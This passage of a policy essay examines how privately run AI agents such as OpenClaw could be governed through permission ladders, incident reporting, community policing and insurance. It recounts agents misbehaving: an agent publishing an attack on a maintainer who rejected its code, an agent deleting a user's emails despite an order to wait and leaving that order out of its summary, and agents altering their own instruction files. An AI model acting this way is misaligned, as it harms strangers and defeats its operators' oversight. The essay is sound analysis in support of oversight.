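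The aircraft rule fits worst when the model provider makes the change. An aircraft owner knows when she has replaced her propeller, but an agent's operator chooses a model by name and may not notice if the provider alters the model, or the filters around it, under the same name. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in August 2026, though to the software's default setting rather than the model. New sessions on several plans moved from asking the user to letting an automatic checker decide, unless the user had chosen a default. The company announced the change, and its figures suggest that the new setting is safer. Still, someone who had deliberately stayed at the equivalent of step 2 by leaving the settings alone would have moved to something like step 3.

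Test results go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic's article compares the company's checker with OpenAI's, but according to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

Some providers offer dated versions of a model that stay the same until the provider retires them. A retesting rule could require agents at steps 3 and 4 to use one, and require the provider to announce the retirement early enough for a new trial. An open-weight model also stays the same until the operator replaces the file on their computer. An operator with neither option could run the same 50 test tasks every night and look for differences. That would reveal a large decline but often miss a small one, since 50 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

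### MJ Rathbun on the ladder

Step 1 would have stopped MJ Rathbun completely. According to Shambaugh, the agent used GitHub's command-line tool to submit code, comment and publish its blog. A read-only GitHub key would have let it study matplotlib and draft an improvement, but not submit code, reply to the refusal or publish the article. GitHub's software would have enforced these limits whatever the model tried to do.

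At step 2, the software would have held the article until the operator approved it, but only a careful operator would have rejected it. This operator would probably have approved it. They had told the agent not to ask, sent instructions such as "respond how you want", and preferred reading the blog to receiving messages. An approval prompt may also show only the command that uploads a file, in which case the operator would have had to open the file and read 1,100 words to check the article.

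At step 3, a read-only key for the agent's own blog would have blocked the article if the rule treats anything the public can read as contact with strangers. But the blog sounds like a private account, and if the rule treats it as one, the article would have passed every numerical cap, since it was one post, cost little and could be taken down. The four-hour timer would have paused the agent before it wrote anything, but the operator could have restarted it without looking at its work.

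Step 4 allows an agent to publish, so only the rule about named people would have applied. Software could check a draft for names, but it would also flag polite mentions of colleagues. Deciding which mentions are attacks requires another model, which can make mistakes. If the rule were only a line in the agent's instructions, it would be no stronger than the instruction in MJ Rathbun's soul document not to be an asshole.

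A ban on self-alteration might have prevented the quarrel described earlier. If the agent wrote some of the combative lines in its soul document, making that file read-only would have kept those lines out. No limit on the agent would have kept out lines that the operator wrote.

The waiting periods would have been the most effective part of the ladder if GitHub or a model provider had enforced them. Two weeks at step 1, at least 15 days at step 2 and three months at step 3 add up to about four months. OpenClaw was less than three months old when the article appeared, so no OpenClaw agent could have reached step 4 by then. Without outside enforcement, the operator, who controlled the machine, could have set every permission to its loosest value on the first day.

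## Could agent operators report failures and police one another?

A trial period works only if somebody counts the agent's failures, and a regulator would need counts from thousands of operators to set sensible limits. In aviation, crash investigators and confidential reports to NASA provide such information, and clubs pass on the lessons. Agent operators have only rough equivalents of these.

### Four incident records

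Three public records cover agent failures or flaws in agents' software. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, invites anyone to report harms and near harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that has gathered about 17,600 incidents and hazards from news articles. Security researchers and software makers publish flaws on a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a fourth public record.

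| Record | Who reports | What it holds | Entries on individuals' agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, though editors find much of the material in the news | Summary, date, developer, user, people harmed, links | About 15 of 73 agent incidents, three of them involving OpenClaw | Settings, logs and a count of use |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, since software collects news articles | AI-written summary, type of harm, industry | At least nine entries name OpenClaw, but few concern one person's agent | Human checking, and one entry per event |
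| CVE list | Researchers and software makers | Product, versions affected, type of flaw | About 680 for OpenClaw, all about the software | Whether the flaw harmed anyone |
| Warner's database | Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics | Summary and causes | None, because the bill is not law | A clear place for individuals, and legal protection for them |

The figure of 73 comes from the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page and is probably too low, because the page lists only a few incidents for each company or product. In one of the 15 cases, an agent tidying a computer desktop deleted a folder of family photographs spanning 15 years. In another, Meta's Muse agent gave out a seller's home address in Toronto and arranged a pickup the seller did not expect. Some of the 15 agents ran on a company's servers, so fewer than 15 were privately run in the strict sense.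 Most of the other 58 incidents involve criminals, businesses or AI companies' own tests.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents that the database added from February to April. Twelve concerned agents or cybersecurity, and four of those involved an individual's agent. From May to July the database added 148 incidents, with 11 in the equivalent group, and only one of those, the incident with Summer Yue's inbox, involved an individual's agent. These numbers can't reveal a trend, because an incident enters the database when an editor finds it, which may be years after it happened. Atherton explains, for example, that the second batch contains many entries from Kosovo because of a deliberate search through local news there.

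The OECD's monitor is larger but less reliable. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, while the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw users* page describes only an attempt. Five days after that OECD entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) combined deleted emails, probably Yue's, with an unrelated security flaw that also has its own entry. The monitor does pick up cases that are easy to miss elsewhere, such as the fake profile in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), which used a real person's photographs without permission.

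CVE records are more precise, but they describe flaws rather than events. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026), a typical OpenClaw record, identifies the software package and gives the flaw's publication date, 11 June. It also includes a November estimate of about a 0.4% chance that attackers would use the flaw in the following 30 days. An investigator couldn't learn from such a record whether anybody lost data. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that has published a proposal for a national reporting hub, makes the same criticism of the CVE system. Yue's case might never appear on a list like this, because no attacker was involved.

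MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into categories. This makes the reports easier to search, but it can't add information that the reports leave out.

### What Warner's bill would add

The bill would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to set up a voluntary reporting system and a public database. Senator Mark Warner's office says the system is modelled on aviation's. One advantage of NIST is that, like NASA, it has no power to punish the people who report. NIST would also have to identify the causes of each incident, including how people had set up and used the AI system.

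The bill is poorly suited to hobbyists. An individual might count as a "private sector entity", or could report through a civil society group, but the text doesn't mention individuals. NIST would give priority to critical infrastructure, very severe harm and systems in wide commercial or government use, so one person's deleted inbox would be a very low priority. A safety incident must also increase the danger to life, health, property or the environment. Yue's emails might count as property, but Scott Shambaugh's reputation and the gym customer's place probably would not. A skill that steals passwords is a better fit, under the bill's separate definition of a security incident.

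NIST would have to consult the system's developer or provider before publishing a safety incident. This could correct mistakes, but it would also let a company argue for a milder account, an opportunity the bill doesn't give the operator or the victim.

Senator Mark Warner and the Republican senator Thom Tillis made a similar proposal for a voluntary database in 2024 (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2024). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would make reporting compulsory, but only for certain model developers.

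### Who could count the use?

Dividing the database's three individual OpenClaw cases by 300,000 to 3 million operators gives a rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Neither rate is believable, and the three cases don't even include Chris Boyd's flood of unwanted messages.

Aviation divides accidents by hours flown, but hours would be a poor measure for agents. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and finds nothing to do accumulates 24 hours a day with no chance of harming a stranger. A better measure would be the number of actions that change something outside the agent's own folder, such as messages, deletions, posts and purchases.

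Model providers could estimate that number because their models request the actions. They would miss agents using open-weight models on home computers, and they can't always tell whether an action succeeded. The OpenClaw software handles both the request and the result, whichever model the operator uses. Its maintainers could offer a setting that sends them a monthly count of each type of action, without any content. The operators who switched it on might be unusually careful, as the homebuilders who answered EAA's survey may have been.

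A provider could also survey a random sample of customers who use OpenClaw. If 20 of 1,000 respondents had seen their agent do something harmful in the past month, the estimated monthly rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. The survey would miss harm that operators never noticed, but it would give a much better estimate of the failure rate than news reports do.

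### What a useful report would contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reporting relies too heavily on public information. That leaves out material such as the user's prompts, the model's reasoning and the agent's browsing history. The case of Yue's inbox is a good test of how much of this material an operator could provide.

| Field | What it would contain in Yue's case | Could the operator supply it? |
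|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The model she chose, and the OpenClaw release | Partly. Only the provider knows whether it altered the model under the same name |
| Instructions | Her order to wait, and any remaining lines telling the agent to be proactive | Yes, if she copied the files before anything changed them |
| Permissions | The agent could delete email as well as read it | Yes |
| Skills | Each add-on, with its author and version | Usually, unless the author has since replaced that version |
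| Log | The agent's actions, her messages, and the summary that left out her order | Mostly, but it also contains other people's emails |
| Harm | The deleted emails, and how many she recovered | Yes, because they were hers |
| Operator's presence | She was watching by phone, and had to run to the computer | Yes, and the times in the log could confirm it |
| Earlier use | The number of actions during the weeks of practice | Yes, if the log goes back far enough |

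The summary is the most important item because, without it, an investigator can't tell whether the model ignored Yue's order or never received it. The model provider would have to fix the first problem, and OpenClaw's maintainers the second. Timing also matters, because Yue's agent added a new rule to its memory after the event, so its files no longer matched the ones it had used.

Most hobbyists would not assemble all this by hand, so OpenClaw could include a command that copies the settings, versions and recent log into one file. The command would remove passwords and let the operator delete private passages before sending the file. The log should be one that the agent can't edit.

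Operators know much less about harm to other people. Andrew Bird can describe what his agent did to the booking system, but he can't say what the other customer lost. Victims know more about the harm than about the agent that caused it. In November, the research group Epoch AI reported that a testing company's agents had tried to exploit Epoch's website. The report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, doesn't name the models because Epoch had not verified them. A complete record would therefore often need a report from each side, matched using details both can see, such as an account name and the time.

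### Protection for reporters, and the victim's claim

An operator whose agent has harmed a stranger has good reasons to keep quiet. Bird's public account of the gym booking could help the customer sue him, and perhaps help a prosecutor. Warner's bill would exempt reports from public-records requests and withhold the names of the people affected unless they agreed to publication, but it would not give immunity to people who report an incident. Its only protection from lawsuits is for AI suppliers to the government that share information about security threats.

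Regulators can't simply copy NASA's system for AI agents. When the FAA waives a penalty, the government gives up its own claim, but cancelling a claim for damages would take compensation away from the victim. The FAA's waiver also excludes accidents, so a similar waiver for agent operators would not cover many of the most important failures, because they have already hurt somebody.

Broad immunity would hurt the few people with large losses, who are the most likely to have a claim worth pursuing. The case for it is that everyone would gain from more reports, while most victims of agents would lose little because they never sue. That is roughly true for small harms, such as a lost place in a gym class.

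A narrower rule would serve both sides better. Courts could refuse to admit the report itself as evidence, as they do with the NTSB's accident reports, while victims could still obtain the original logs. Operators should also get this protection only if they tell the victim or the website where the harm occurred. Otherwise an operator could report confidentially and the gym customer would never learn what had happened.

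Hobbyists may fear losing an account more than being sued, and the government can't waive that penalty. GitHub or a model provider could promise not to close an account over a first, unintentional failure if the operator reported it within ten days. The promise would have to exclude failures that cause serious harm, and a company might still prefer to remove a troublesome customer.

### What OpenClaw's community can see and punish

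OpenClaw's foundation is the nearest thing agent operators have to a national association, but it knows very little about them. Its maintainers learn of failures from bug reports and public conversations. They can reject someone's code or ban someone from the project's chat groups, but they can't stop that person from running the software, because its licence lets anyone use and copy it.

The foundation can change its software's default settings, a power no radio club ever had. If agents had to ask by default before writing to a new person, every operator who installed the update and kept the defaults would have a safer agent. Careless operators are probably the least likely to change defaults, so this would reach many of the people who never attend a meeting.

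ClawHub's screening of skills comes closest to policing. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page, the security company Bitdefender examined a sample of skills in February 2026 and judged about 17% to be malicious, many of them copies under slightly different names. Scanners can catch known malicious code and moderators can remove a listing, but its author can return under another name. The 17% figure measures the problem but not the effect of screening, which Bitdefender could measure by examining a new sample with the same method.

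People can abuse a system that lets users report bad skills. According to vuln.today, a site that tracks software flaws, four ordinary accounts could hide any skill on ClawHub, including official ones, by reporting it, without a moderator's involvement. A fix for this flaw is available. Requiring more reports would make it harder for a few people to remove a competitor's work, but it would also leave malicious skills up for longer. The radio monitors have less of this problem because they are trained volunteers whose identities ARRL has checked. ClawHub could hide a reported skill for a day while a moderator reviewed it, and ignore future reports from people who abused the system.

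### Open-source projects and user meetings

The projects that receive agents' contributions have stricter rules than the community that runs the agents. Matplotlib requires that a human understand each change. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, a program for running virtual machines, adopted a similar policy in 2025. Maintainers can spot an agent from its style, its volume of work or its round-the-clock activity. They can close its requests and block its account.

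These rules work best against agents that are easy to recognise. If a person submits good code under their own name, a maintainer may never know that an agent wrote it. A block also protects only the project that imposes it, and MJ Rathbun kept submitting code elsewhere after matplotlib turned the agent away. Projects don't always control their own agents either. Atherton lists another case, in which an agent belonging to the medical data project DisMech completed a task that the project's maintainers had set aside for a newcomer to learn from. MJ Rathbun had taken a similar task.

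The evidence that any of this works is anecdotal. A group of similar projects could test a rule by each introducing it on a randomly chosen date and comparing the hours their maintainers spent on unwanted contributions before and after.

People at user meetings see only what others choose to show, and exclusion from a meeting is hardly a punishment. Meetings also reach only a small minority of operators, between 1% and 10% even if the nearly 30,000 sign-ups were all different people. Like EAA's volunteer advisers, experienced operators at meetings could still help beginners by reviewing an agent's permissions before it gets access to a real inbox.

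### Could these groups become examiners and monitors?

One reason for optimism is that the hobby is young. ARRL was founded two years after the first radio licensing law, and amateurs did not take over the exams until the 1980s. OpenClaw already has people who understand the software, regular meetings and a public list of faults. If 500 volunteers each tested five agents a month, for example with a dummy inbox containing a hidden instruction, they could test 30,000 a year. At that rate, covering 300,000 operators once would take ten years, but volunteers might be able to cover those who want their agents to publish or contact strangers.

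Official recognition could give people a reason to take such a test. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that under Warner's AI AGENT Act, certification by a recognised body would lead regulators to presume an agent's provider complied unless someone proved otherwise. A foundation or users' association could apply to become a recognised body. Volunteers could also collect evidence about agents that repeatedly bother open-source projects and send it to GitHub, as the Volunteer Monitors send theirs to the FCC.

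The pessimistic case seems stronger for now. Operators don't need a club to get an agent, learn to use it or keep it running. Volunteers usually can't identify the person behind a misbehaving account, so they have nobody to advise or warn. GitHub has no agreement to give volunteers' cases priority, and amateur radio's volunteer observers lost heart when the FCC stopped acting on their reports.

Agent operators also lack a shared resource they fear losing, which matters for most of Ostrom's conditions. The closest thing they have is websites' tolerance of agents. When careless operators flood a project with bad code, its maintainers may ban all agents, and careful operators lose access too. But an operator can often evade such a ban by having the agent pose as a person, while a radio amateur can't escape a crowded band so easily.

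Communities may therefore come to teach and test people who already want to behave well. They are unlikely to monitor everyone else effectively unless websites or model providers give people a reason to join or to pass a test.

### Platforms and insurers as substitutes

Platforms and model providers can act without waiting for operators to join a reporting scheme. GitHub, for example, could have automatically flagged MJ Rathbun's round-the-clock activity. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected and blocked a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. That case involved suspected state hackers, so it is better evidence that a provider can find serious misuse than that it would notice an insulting article. Closer monitoring would also reduce privacy.

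Companies choose which incidents to disclose, and a booking company may prefer to fix a flaw quietly. Laws can limit that choice, as EU data protection law does by requiring organisations to notify the authorities of many personal data breaches. The AI Incident Database includes a breach reported to Spain's regulator in which an AI agent changed personal data and accessed invoices. Under Warner's AI AGENT Act, the FTC could also calculate a refusal rate by dividing platforms' reports of refused agents by the number of registered agents, but this would not measure how often agents cause harm.

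Insurers also have a motive to watch operators, since they pay when something goes wrong. Some insurers required homebuilders to take training, and an insurer could similarly require an agent to have its own accounts, a protected log and a trial period. The insurer would also know how many claims it had paid and how many agents it covered, while none of the incident records provide both figures.

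Insurance premiums might be surprisingly low. If agents caused 1,000 claims a year averaging $5,000, the total would be $5 million. Before the insurer's own costs, that is about $17 each for 300,000 operators, or less than $2 each for 3 million. But an insurer that collects $17 per operator can't afford to inspect anyone's settings, so it would probably rely on a questionnaire and check the answers only after a claim.

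Household liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, so an operator would usually need separate cover for lost data or a damaged reputation. Few hobbyists would buy it voluntarily. Someone who runs an agent anonymously expects never to face a claim, and would have reason to buy cover only if a website or model provider demanded proof of insurance.
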